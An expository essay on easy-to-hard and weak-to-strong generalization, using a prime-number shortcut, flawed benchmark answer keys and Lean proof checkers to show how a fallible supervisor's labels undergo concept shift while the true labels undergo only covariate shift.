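# Fixed Truth and a Diverging Supervisor: What Changes When Problems Get Harder

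## Easy problems, hard problems and the two labeling rules

Easy-to-hard generalization is how well a model performs on hard problems after training only on labeled easy ones. Researchers study it because the people who supply the labels make more mistakes as problems get harder, even though the correct answers remain fixed. For example, neither 119 nor 899 is prime, but someone dividing by hand is more likely to be right about 119. A model trained on that person's answers for small numbers might give correct answers for large ones, or it might give the answers the person would have given, including the mistakes.

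The training here is supervised training. Someone collects problems x₁, …, xₙ and attaches a label yᵢ to each, and a learning algorithm then searches a family of candidate functions for the one that errs least on the collection. Kouw and Loog (2018), in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, write the quantity that training minimizes as an average loss:

R̂(h) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

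Here h is a candidate function and ℓ is the loss, which in the simplest case is 1 if the function's output differs from the label and 0 if it matches. The formula uses the labels yᵢ as the labeler wrote them, whether or not they are correct, so a wrong label counts as much as a right one. A function generalizes if it also does well on problems outside the collection. With enough examples, statistical theory gives good reason to expect this for new problems from the same source. It gives no such assurance for problems from elsewhere, such as harder ones, without further assumptions.

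### Why labels on hard problems are scarce or wrong

Hard questions need specialists, who are expensive and still make mistakes. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, cite a finding that PhD holders and PhD students err on as many as 40% of some specialized physics problems, all of which have objective answers. They also list ways a problem can be hard for people. Only trained people may be able to solve it, or people may take longer over it or be less sure of the result. People of similar expertise may disagree about the answer while agreeing that there is one. Experts may also know a reliable method that takes too many resources to run every time, as in the prime-number example below.

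Audits of existing answer keys give some idea of the scale. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions that developers use to test language models. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts review the set with help from language models. They found that 668 questions passed as released, 1,143 needed revision and 689 remained uncertain. Some revisions changed only the written explanation or corrected notation, so these counts don't mean that three quarters of the answers were wrong. But among the defects found in answers to mathematics questions, 89% were incorrect answers rather than vague or incomplete ones.

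One of the wrong answers concerned speculative decoding, a technique in which one model drafts text and a second model accepts or rejects each piece. The question was what the acceptance rate would be if the same model did both. The correct answer is exactly 1, but the key gave a rate below 1 on the grounds that different routines on the graphics chip produce slightly different numbers, a mistake that takes some expertise to make.

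An incorrect answer key also causes correct answers to be marked wrong. On the questions with a revised problem or answer, the measured accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 14% to 52% after the corrections. Part of that gain could be an artifact, because language models helped flag the errors, though human experts made the final decisions.

Code has a similar problem. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 repair tasks from open-source Python projects, and a fix is labeled correct if it passes hidden tests. Although three engineers had vetted each task, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports material flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the 138 tasks the company re-examined. In one flawed task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the task description never mentions that name, so a working fix that uses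 any other name fails. OpenAI picked those 138 because one of its models did not solve them consistently, so the 59.4% is a rate among suspicious tasks. Even if the other 362 were flawless, the flawed tasks would make up about 16% of the set.

With research mathematics the grading itself is slow. In February 2026 OpenAI (2026) published model-written proofs for the ten problems of First Proof, a test on research-level mathematics. The company at first thought its proof for problem 2 was likely correct, then changed its mind after the organizers' commentary and further analysis by outsiders. Scientific American reported that experts would need days to vet the submissions properly. Older collections of graded proofs suffer too: *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) judges the human grades in one large collection too noisy for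 testing strong automatic graders. (A proof in a formal language that a computer can check line by line avoids all this, but somebody has to state the problem correctly in that language first.)

So one might leave out the hard labels, train the model on easy problems, where the labels are right, and rely on generalization for the rest. Hase and colleagues conjecture that this can work because a language model has already learned much of the relevant knowledge from its earlier training on text, and easy examples are enough to draw it out. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) discusses the same strategy for research tasks that lack clear right answers, and notes that anyone who cannot evaluate performance on the real task cannot directly measure whether the training carried over. That difficulty also applies to problems that do have clear right answers.

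### Two rules and two distributions

For each problem x, the true rule f gives the correct label f(x), and the supervisor's rule s gives the label s(x) that the human or weaker model would assign. Having s assign a single label to each problem is a simplification, because a real person may answer the same question differently on different days.

Now rank the problems by difficulty, for instance numbers by their size. The easy region runs from the easiest problem up to, but not including, the first one that the supervisor gets wrong, so that s(x) = f(x) for every problem in it. All problems from that first mistake onward form the hard region, including those that the supervisor gets right. The hard problems on which the two rules differ make up the disagreement set:

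D = {x in the hard region : s(x) ≠ f(x)}

D is usually much smaller than the hard region, because a supervisor who has become unreliable still gets many answers right. D is also much harder to find, because identifying its members requires knowing f, while surface features such as the size of a number or the school grade of a question often show that a problem is in the hard region. Hase and colleagues likewise define hardness by people's ability to label correctly, but then use proxies such as grade level, question length and the number of reasoning steps.

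The kind of error matters as well as the number of errors. A systematic error is predictable from the problem, so a learner can reproduce it. For example, a learner can pick up a labeler's tendency to misjudge every problem of a certain type, but not occasional slips of the finger, which follow no pattern.

Training and use also involve different problems. Let P be the source distribution, from which the training problems come, and Q the target distribution, the problems one cares about; here P covers easy problems and Q hard ones. With labels attached, each becomes a distribution over pairs (x, y), and each splits into two factors. P(x, y) = P(y | x) · P(x), where P(x) is how often problem x turns up and P(y | x) is how likely label y is once x has turned up. Two kinds of shift get their names from the factor that changes:

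- Covariate shift: P(x) ≠ Q(x), while P(y | x) = Q(y | x).
- Concept shift: P(y | x) ≠ Q(y | x).

The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, from Dive into Deep Learning, gives an everyday example of each. In the example of covariate shift, a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs has to sort cartoons of them. The pictures look quite different, but the correct label for a cartoon cat is still "cat". In the example of concept shift, the same can of cola is called a "soda" in one region of the United States and a "pop" in another.

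Kouw and Loog add the condition P(x) = Q(x) to their definition of concept shift to isolate the change in labels given the input, but in practice the distribution of inputs can change at the same time. Statisticians also speak of posterior drift, the term that *Understanding Concept Drift* (2017) uses for a change in the distribution of labels given the input. Concept shift is the harder of the two shifts to repair. Kouw and Loog consider adaptation to it impossible without labeled examples from the target, and reliable labels are missing when the target consists of hard problems.

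### A supervisor who divides by four primes

One example task is to decide whether a whole number n, 2 or larger, is prime. The true rule f labels n prime if its only divisors are 1 and itself. The supervisor uses a shortcut that labels n prime if it is 2, 3, 5 or 7, or if none of these divides it.

The shortcut is always right for numbers from 2 to 120. Suppose n is composite, so that n = a · b with 1 < a ≤ b. Then a · a ≤ n ≤ 120, so a is at most 10, because 11 · 11 = 121. Every whole number from 2 to 10 is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7, so one of these four divides a and therefore n, and the supervisor correctly calls n composite. If n is prime, either it is one of the four or none of them divides it, and the supervisor correctly calls it prime in both cases.

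The argument for primes holds for n of any size, so the supervisor never rejects a true prime. Its only errors are composites that it calls prime. The argument for composites first fails at 121 (11 · 11), which the supervisor calls prime because it has no prime factor smaller than 11. The next failures are 143 (11 · 13), 169 (13 · 13) and 187 (11 · 17).

Let P pick evenly among the numbers from 2 to 120, and Q among those from 121 to 1000. The counts are:

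| | Easy region, 2 to 120 | Hard region, 121 to 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 119 | 880 |
| Primes | 30 | 138 |
| Composites | 89 | 742 |
| Composites the supervisor calls prime | 0 | 63 |
| Supervisor's error rate | 0% | 7.2% |

The 63 composites in the fourth row are the disagreement set. Each is a product of exactly two primes, both 11 or larger, since three such primes multiply to at least 1331, which is too large for this range. The supervisor's errors are therefore systematic. It labels the other 817 hard numbers correctly.

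The supervisor's error rate is only 7.2%, mainly because most composites have a small factor that reveals them. It is less reliable for finding primes, since 63 of the 201 hard numbers it labels prime, or nearly one in three, are composite.

### Easy-to-hard and weak-to-strong generalization

The worry about supervisors of this sort comes from AI safety research. In 2021 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked whether a model trained to answer honestly on questions people can check will also answer honestly on questions they cannot check. Within a few years, researchers ran experiments on related questions, using two designs that are easy to confuse.

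In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and then trained a much larger model on those labels, including the wrong ones. The small model stands in for a human supervisor and the large one for a future system more capable than its supervisor. Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when the stronger model outperforms its weaker supervisor. The larger model generally did so in these experiments, though usually by less than it would have if trained on correct labels.

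In an easy-to-hard experiment, the labels are correct and the training problems are all easy. Burns and colleagues also tried this, in an appendix, and Hase and colleagues made it their main subject a month later, with encouraging results. Sun and colleagues took it up the same year, asking, according to *DART* (2026), how models that learn only from human labels could solve problems harder than those in their training data. The phrase "easy-to-hard" is also used in research on networks that learn algorithms, where "harder" means a larger instance, such as a longer list to sort. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) describes a fast-growing area with conflicting findings.

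The prime numbers show how much the two designs differ. A weak-to-strong experiment could use the supervisor's labels on all 999 numbers from 2 to 1000, and 63 of those labels would be false. To call 121 composite, the model would have to contradict a label in its training data. An easy-to-hard experiment would use only the 119 numbers from 2 to 120, all labeled correctly, and would include no label for 121. Burns and colleagues call the easy-to-hard setup "a classic covariate shift problem" and associate their main experiments more with concept shift and noisy labels. They leave open which setup better models people supervising systems more capable than themselves.

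## When the correct answer does not depend on difficulty

The supervisor who divides by 2, 3, 5 and 7 first makes a mistake at 121. A supervisor who also divides by 11 gets 121 right and first makes a mistake at 169 (13 · 13), and the disagreement set up to 1000 shrinks from 63 numbers to 43. Difficulty depends on the solver as well as the problem, so the hard region changes with the supervisor. The label f(x) depends only on the problem x, so 121 is composite whoever does the dividing.

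For f to be fixed in this way, the problem has to specify everything the answer depends on. "Does x² = 2 have a solution?" does not, because the answer is no if x must be a fraction and yes if x can be any real number. The question is ambiguous rather than hard, and it has a definite answer once we specify which numbers are allowed.

### Answers, proofs and programs

The simplest case is a numerical answer, such as the permanent of a square table of numbers. The permanent is the sum of the products from every way of choosing one entry from each row with no two in the same column. The table with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) has the permanent 1 · 4 + 2 · 3 = 10.

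A 100-by-100 table of zeros and ones also has exactly one permanent. But the best known general method for computing it takes about 2ⁿ steps for n rows, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. For n = 100 that is about 10³⁰ steps, or some 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second. Perhaps nobody will ever learn the permanent of a typical table of this size, but any proposed value is still either right or wrong. The determinant has the same definition except that half the products get a minus sign, but a computer can find it quickly even for large tables.

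Proofs are the second case. Every line of a fully formal proof is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of a fixed list of rules, so the proof's validity depends only on its text and the rules. An invalid proof can still end in a true statement, so "valid" and "true" are separate labels. Published proofs skip routine steps, and readers differ about what is routine. Such a proof can be clearly labeled valid or invalid only once readers agree how large a gap it may leave.

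People find long proofs hard to label as correct or incorrect even when they agree on the standard. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 129 pages long, and Anthropic says that verifying it took months of painstaking work. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow admits that he gave up on fully understanding several famous proofs in his own field, including the original proof of the PCP theorem, a result about how little of a suitably written proof a checker needs to read. For such results, he writes, one sometimes has to trust the authors and other readers. Irit Dinur later found a simpler proof of the PCP theorem, which made the theorem easier to check but did not change whether it was true.

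The third case is a program with a precise specification, which defines the allowed inputs and the acceptable outputs for each. The program is correct if its output is acceptable for every allowed input. A function that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of inputs, far too many to test, but that affects only how someone can find out whether the function is correct.

Most software has no such specification. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with bugs in which a program breaks implicit rules for how it should work. These bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. If the rules exist only in the developers' heads, f is only as definite as their intentions, and the developers may never have considered some inputs.

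### Definite answers that no general method finds

A question can have a definite answer even if no procedure answers all questions of its kind. The standard example is whether a program eventually stops or runs forever on a given input. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide this in every case.

Suppose a program H could always tell whether a given program stops on a given input. Someone could then write a program T that takes the text of any program p and uses H to find out whether p stops when given its own text. If H outputs "stops", T runs forever, and if H outputs "runs forever", T stops. When T is given its own text, H's output about T is wrong either way, so H can't exist. But any program that someone actually writes still either stops or doesn't.

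The Collatz procedure shows what this means for labels. It takes a whole number N, halves it if it is even or replaces it with 3N + 1 if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. Starting from 6, the sequence is 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The Collatz conjecture is that every starting number reaches 1. Paulson (2026) noted in July, in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, that extensive testing had not found a counterexample.

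Suppose a supervisor runs the procedure for 100 steps and labels a starting number "never stops" if it hasn't reached 1 by then. The supervisor labels every number from 1 to 26 correctly but gets 27 wrong, because 27 takes 111 steps. A higher limit would fix this mistake, but some larger numbers would exceed the new limit and still be mislabeled. Running a program can confirm that it stops, but showing that it never stops requires a proof.

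For some statements, people dispute whether a correct label exists at all. The continuum hypothesis states that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. Together, Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the usual axioms of set theory, if consistent, can neither prove nor refute it. Gödel still thought that it was either true or false, and that better axioms might settle the matter. Others think that there are many equally legitimate universes of sets, and that the hypothesis holds in some and fails in others. On that view, f has no value for the hypothesis until someone picks a universe.

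The question of whether the hypothesis follows from the usual axioms still has a definite answer. Some questions about programs are also independent of the axioms. A program that searches for a contradiction in the axioms will run forever if they are consistent, but then the axioms cannot prove that it will. Few mathematicians doubt that this program either stops or doesn't, since the question concerns one definite computation. School problems and software repairs rarely involve either kind of question.

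### Answer keys and test suites as supervisors

Some person or process produced the labels that researchers usually call a dataset's "ground truth". In an answer key, each label is what the question's author believed, so the key records s. Wrong entries, like those Zhai and colleagues found in Humanity's Last Exam, reward the wrong behavior. If 10% of a key is wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 90%, below the 100% scored by a model that reproduces the key, mistakes included.

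For code, the usual labeler is a test suite, a finite list of inputs with their expected outputs. The problem x is now a program and its specification. The true rule f labels x "correct" if the program meets the specification on every input, and the supervisor's rule s does so if the program passes the tests.

Suppose a specification asks for a function that identifies leap years in the Gregorian calendar. A leap year must be divisible by 4, and a century year must also be divisible by 400. A programmer forgets the rule for century years and checks only `year % 4 == 0`. The test suite covers every year from 1901 to 2099, with the right answer for each. The program passes all 199 tests because the only century year among them, 2000, is divisible by 400. It gives the wrong answer for three years in every 400, including 1900 and 2100. A learner rewarded for passing these tests earns no extra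 reward for learning the century rule.

A suite like this errs in one direction only. It can accept an incorrect program, but it never rejects a correct one, because each expected output follows from the specification. Real suites can also ask for things that the task never mentioned. OpenAI found many such cases in its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, in which at least six software engineers reviewed each of the 138 selected tasks. The flawed 59.4% break down as follows:

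| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow | 35.5% | They demand one particular implementation, such as a function with an unstated name |
| Tests too wide | 18.8% | They check behavior that the description leaves out |
| Other flaws | 5.1% | Various |

One of the tasks with overly broad tests comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. The bug in the task description is that a function for solving equations such as x⁵ = a in modular arithmetic misses the solution x = 0. The original programmer fixed two other bugs in the same change, and the tests check all three fixes. Models often fixed the described bug but failed the tests for the other two.

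Picking tasks that a model struggles to solve is a good way to find tests that reject correct code but a poor way to find tests that accept incorrect code. The 59.4% figure therefore doesn't measure how common errors like the leap-year one are.

Some models passed the flawed tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. The tests for one task require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the release notes of Django, the software under repair. Someone who knew only the task could not have worked out that the tests required it. OpenAI no longer reports scores on the set, and the research organization Epoch AI marks the benchmark as flawed on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

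### Proof checkers as labelers of hard problems

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. After a person or model writes a statement and then its proof, Lean translates the proof into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each step against fixed logical rules. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that a language model can therefore produce nonsense without doing harm, because the checker rejects the invalid proof and the model has to try again.

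The kernel's work depends on the formal proof it checks, not on how hard that proof was to find. Checking a proof of a hard theorem can still take a lot of computing. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that an attempt to compile it ran out of memory, and that the job needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

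If Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the statement follows from the axioms. A rejection shows only that the proof is bad, and the statement may still be true. Labeling a statement false requires a proof of its negation, so Lean can label a hard statement only after a person or a model has solved it.

In 2026 models did this for some very hard statements. On November 23 Anthropic and, later the same day, OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant had conjectured in the late 1970s. The conjecture concerns algebraic circuits, which compute a result from variables and constants by adding and multiplying, and can reuse intermediate results. VP contains the families of polynomials that can be computed by circuits whose size grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The determinant belongs to VP. VNP is a larger class that contains the permanent, and the two classes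 are equal only if the permanent also has circuits this small.

It does not. As Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains, Anthropic's proof shows that a circuit for the permanent of an n × n table needs a size of at least

2^(c · (log n)^(4/3))

for some constant c above zero. Any fixed power nᵏ can be written as 2^(k · log n), with the logarithm to base 2. As n grows, (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows any fixed multiple of log n, so the bound exceeds every such power. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3.

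Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, reports that Anthropic's paper has 70 pages and its Lean version about 73,000 lines. The company published both before any mathematician had gone through the proof. The label "correct" came from the Lean kernel, a certification that Aaronson considers well beyond what a journal would normally require.

The kernel is also a program, so it can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI assistance, which the kernel accepted. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) traces the error to a missing check in the kernel. The disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a separately written checker, because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the bug report.

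Paulson takes the episode as evidence against relying on second checkers, since he knows of no case in which one caught an error that the main kernel had missed. de Moura, who created Lean, draws the opposite lesson because the false proof needed two different bugs in two programs, and an up-to-date nanoda would have stopped it. The dispute matters less now that Lean comes with more and better checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one of them, con-leche, which has been proved never to accept a contradiction, assuming that set theory is consistent. A bug in the software that compiles or runs con-leche could still cause an error, so there is also a version in a different programming language. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), by con-leche's developer, recounts how mathematicians used it to check a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in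 November.

Proof checkers can also label programs, and their labels cover the inputs that a test suite leaves out. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs used to take experts years. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on large numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the project converted these tests into formal specifications, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes makes the program fail. The proofs total about 180 million lines in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean.

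Along the way, Claude found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, including one in the widely used library libexpat that lets certain inputs overflow a memory buffer. Until then, the tests had in effect labeled this code safe. The new proofs mostly concern memory errors, however, so a program can pass and still compute the wrong result, as the leap-year function would. For zlib, the compression code in the Linux kernel, the project also proved that the code follows the published standard for its data format.

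### Does the formal statement mean what its author intended?

A checker verifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but somebody still has to judge whether that statement expresses the intended theorem. Xena gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 with n = 3 is a counterexample.

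Someone would notice that slip, because nobody could prove the statement. A slip that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous. Suppose someone formalizes a conjecture about certain numbers and mistakenly requires each number to be both even and odd. No such numbers exist, so the statement is vacuously true, and the kernel will accept a one-line proof.

An expert in Lean can usually judge a short statement by reading it, but some statements rest on many definitions. The Lean statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The company Axiom has a machine-checked proof of it. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions carefully, and regards the proof's existence as the best evidence that they are right. That is reasonable evidence,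 since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove, but it is weaker than the evidence the kernel provides for the proof itself.

Sometimes the formal statement is correct but isn't the paper's main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some with Lean code. In around 38 of the 290 results that have code, the code doesn't state the main theorem. One of these papers proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never said the code covered every main theorem, but anyone who assumed that Lean had checked the main theorem of every paper with code would have mislabeled all of them. Three of the papers without Lean code have since been retracted over a sign error.

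With a proof checker, a human supervisor has to read the statement and its definitions rather than the whole proof. This still gets harder as the mathematics does, and the supervisor can make mistakes.

Questions of taste or value may have no fixed label for the supervisor to miss. Even in mathematics, where the validity of a formal proof is the same for every reader, whether an explanation is good may depend on who is reading. Computational Complexity mentions a colleague of Fortnow's who thinks that a badly written proof leads to better understanding because the reader has to work out the details, but plenty of readers would rather have the details. The label for such a question may be a function f(x, j) of the problem x and the judge j, in which case two judges can disagree without either being mistaken. We can make the question definite by fixing the judge, for instance by asking which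 of two explanations most first-year students prefer. Philosophers disagree about whether moral questions also depend on the judge. Moral realists think that these questions have answers which nobody's opinion changes, and if they are right, a supervisor can be wrong about them in the same sense as about 121.

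## Why the same change is covariate shift for the truth and concept shift for the supervisor

Suppose the problems change from the numbers 2–120 to the numbers 121–1000. Every number keeps its true label, but the labels from the supervisor who divides by 2, 3, 5 and 7 become less reliable. Writing out the joint distributions of problems and labels shows why this change is covariate shift for the true labels and concept shift for the supervisor's labels.

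### With true labels, only the inputs change

If every label is correct, the two joint distributions are

P(x, y) = P(x) · 1[y = f(x)]

Q(x, y) = Q(x) · 1[y = f(x)]

The last factor equals 1 if y is the correct label for x, and 0 otherwise. For instance, 11 has probability 1/119 under P, and 11 is prime, so P(11, prime) = 1/119 and P(11, composite) = 0. Similarly, Q(121, composite) = 1/880 and Q(121, prime) = 0. The last factor is the same function in both formulas, so this is covariate shift: the distributions differ only in how often each number appears.

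The share of primes does fall, from 25.2% (30 of 119) to 15.7% (138 of 880), because primes are rarer among larger numbers. No number has changed its label, and covariate shift allows the overall frequency of a label to change in this way. Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, gives the general result that if the inputs determine the label, every change of distribution satisfies the condition for covariate shift, so it makes no difference how much harder the new problems are.

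However, no number belongs to both regions. Under the source distribution, P(x, y) and P(x) are both zero at x = 121, so the conditional probability P(y | x) = P(x, y) / P(x) is undefined there, and the source distribution alone assigns no label to 121. A common measure of concept shift is the average difference between the source's labeling function and the target's. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that this average is ill-defined when some target inputs never occur in the source, because the source's function could take any value there.

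Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, avoid the problem by comparing labels only on inputs common to both distributions. The two regions in the prime example share no inputs, so their data can't confirm that the labeling rule stayed the same. We know it did because the definition of a prime number determines the label of 121, whether or not anyone has trained on it.

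Chen and Xia propose another remedy, which is to pair source inputs with nearby target inputs and measure how much the labels differ within the pairs. This measure is always well defined, and they use it to bound a model's error on the target. For whole numbers, though, it would show concept shift even with perfect labels. Since 25.2% of the easy numbers are prime and only 15.7% of the hard ones are, at least 9.5% of pairs must have different labels, however the numbers are paired. For example, 113 is prime and the nearby 121 is not, although the same rule labels both. The measure is better suited to problems where similar inputs usually share a label, as two slightly different photographs of one cat do.

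### The supervisor's labels lose some of their meaning

If someone uses the supervisor's labels as a stand-in for the truth, every number labeled prime in the easy region is in fact prime. In the hard region, only 138 of the 201 numbers labeled prime are (68.7%). The share of composite numbers that the supervisor labels prime rises from 0 in the easy region to 8.5% (63 of 742) in the hard region.

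The supervisor still never labels a prime as composite, so all 679 hard numbers it labels composite are composite. The label "composite" therefore means the same in both regions. In the hard region, however, the label "prime" means only "has no prime factor of 7 or less", which is also true of composites such as 121.

The same fact also fits the strict definition of concept shift, in which the inputs stay the same while the labels change. Two answer keys for the same 880 hard numbers, one with the supervisor's labels and one with the true labels, differ in 63 places. The corresponding keys for the 119 easy numbers agree everywhere. In this sense, moving to harder problems produces a concept shift between the supervisor and the truth.

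Statisticians have studied this comparison under the name posterior drift. *A Generalized Neyman-Pearson Criterion for Optimal Domain Adaptation* (Scott, 2018) presents a model in which each problem has a true label and a label from a human annotator. The learner trains on the annotator's labels but has to predict the true ones. Scott assumes that the more likely a problem is to have the true label 1, the more likely the annotator is to label it 1.

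The supervisor who divides by four primes breaks this condition. 121 and 122 are equally certain to be composite, yet the supervisor calls 121 prime and 122 composite. *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Classification* (Cai and Wei, 2019) makes a weaker assumption, that annotators do no worse than random guessing on any problem. Someone who labels every easy number correctly and each hard number correctly with a probability of 70% would satisfy it, but this supervisor is wrong about 121 every time. Both sets of results therefore cover labelers who make occasional slips, but not the systematic errors in the disagreement set.

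### Does the supervisor's own rule change?

The supervisor uses the same shortcut above 120 as below, so it would call 121 prime whether the number came up in training or afterwards. The joint distributions of numbers and the supervisor's labels are P(x) · 1[y = s(x)] and Q(x) · 1[y = s(x)], which again differ only in the first factor. A learner predicting the supervisor's labels therefore faces covariate shift too.

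The definition of covariate shift applies to any fixed labeling function, whether or not its labels are true. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) defines its setting with a single labeling function whose value on each input is the "ground truth", but the mathematics would be the same if that function were s.

So it is too quick to say that the truth stays fixed while the supervisor's rule shifts. The statement is exact only if at least one of the following holds:

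- "Shifts" means that s, which agreed with f on the easy problems, disagrees with it on some of the hard ones.
- The labeling procedure really changes, so that one and the same problem would get a different label under the new procedure.
- The learner's description of the problem omits something that the label depends on.

The 63 wrong entries are an example of disagreement with f. A change of procedure would occur if a company sent numbers up to 120 to careful staff, who divide by 2, 3, 5 and 7, and larger numbers to a hurried crew, who divide only by 2, 3 and 5. The number 91 is 7 · 13, so the staff would call it composite and the crew would call it prime. Cai and Wei give a real case of this kind from crowdsourcing, where members of the public supply many cheap answers and experts supply a few better ones. They treat the difference in accuracy as posterior drift.

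Formally, "staff up to 120, crew above 120" is a single rule, since it gives every number one label. Tasche notes that when the source and the target have no inputs in common, some rule always fits both, although nobody could learn all of it from the source. But by that standard, any two labelers who never saw the same problem would count as one labeler.

A more useful test is whether a problem would get the same label under the other arrangement. The definition of a prime gives 91 the same label in any batch, and so does a supervisor with a fixed method, but the company's label for 91 depends on who receives it. By this test, a person who guesses at every number above 120 is following one fixed rule, though a random one, while a person who starts guessing after an hour's work, whatever the number, is not.

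The distinction affects how to reduce the errors. If hard problems get worse labels because the labelers are rushed, giving them more time will help. If the supervisor is using a fixed shortcut, more time changes nothing, and the supervisor has to learn a better method, such as also dividing by 11.

### When the description of a problem leaves something out

A label can depend on facts that the learner never sees. For example, the answer to the earlier question "Does x² = 2 have a solution?" is no if x must be a fraction and yes if x can be any real number. Suppose one textbook means fractions 90% of the time and real numbers 10% of the time, and a second textbook reverses these proportions. For a learner who sees only the words, the probability of the label "yes" rises from 10% in the first textbook to 90% in the second. This is concept shift, even though the answer to each fully stated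 question stays the same. If every question named the permitted numbers, only the mix of questions would change, which is covariate shift.

Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, build a model of weak-to-strong generalization on this mechanism, which they call latent concept shift. An unobserved variable K has values k that stand for different ways in which a language model can produce its answer. In their notation,

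p(y | x) = Σ p(k | x) · p(y | x, k)

where the sum runs over the values of K. For each k, the distribution of correct outputs y is the same in the source and the target, but the weights p(k | x) differ. The relation between x and y therefore changes as well. They treat the weaker model's labels as a separate variable, y′, and let the distribution of y′ given x and k change too. Their framework thus keeps the correct output apart from the weak label, as f and s do.

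The same issue arises with data on people. Cai and colleagues discuss a model that uses demographic facts to predict whether someone has a job. Its accuracy is 70% in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% in Maryland. In their experiments, leaving education out of the inputs makes the remaining facts relate to employment differently in two states. One remedy they suggest is to look for more inputs that make the relation stable again.

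The added input can be simple. *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (2022) covers data whose entries go missing at different rates in the source and the target. Adding a record of which entries are missing turns the problem back into covariate shift if the entries go missing independently of the other inputs, or depending only on inputs that are always recorded.

### A description that reverses the verdict

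Suppose the learner sees only the remainder of n after division by 210. Since 210 = 2 · 3 · 5 · 7, the remainder determines whether any of these four primes divides n, which is all the supervisor's shortcut uses, apart from its exception for 2, 3, 5 and 7 themselves. To avoid that exception, we start the easy region at 8 instead of 2.

The remainder 11 comes from just one easy number, 11 itself, which is prime. In the hard region it comes from four numbers:

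| n | Factors | True label | Supervisor's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 221 | 13 · 17 | Composite | Prime |
| 431 | none | Prime | Prime |
| 641 | none | Prime | Prime |
| 851 | 23 · 37 | Composite | Prime |

Given the remainder 11, the chance that a number is prime falls from 100% in the first region to 50% in the second, but the chance that the supervisor calls it prime is 100% in both. When numbers are described by their remainders, then, the truth undergoes concept shift and the supervisor's labels undergo only covariate shift, the reverse of the usual conclusion.

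Other remainders behave similarly. Each of the 26 primes from 11 to 113 has its own remainder, which comes up four times in the hard region, giving 104 numbers. The supervisor labels all of them prime, but only 69 are. The errors are not spread evenly across remainders. For example, the remainder 13 yields 223, 433, 643 and 853, which are all prime.

Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, give the general formula behind this. Suppose that a function φ turns each input x into a shorter description z = φ(x). For inputs that one can list, such as whole numbers, the target's label probabilities given z are

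Q(y | z) = Σ p(y | x) · Q(x) / Σ Q(x)

Both sums run over the inputs x that share the description z. The rule p(y | x) is the same in the source and the target, but the target's formula averages it with weights Q(x) and the source's with weights P(x). If the inputs that share a description have different labels, changing the weights changes the average. For the remainder 11, the source puts all its weight on one prime, while the target spreads its weight over two primes and two composites.

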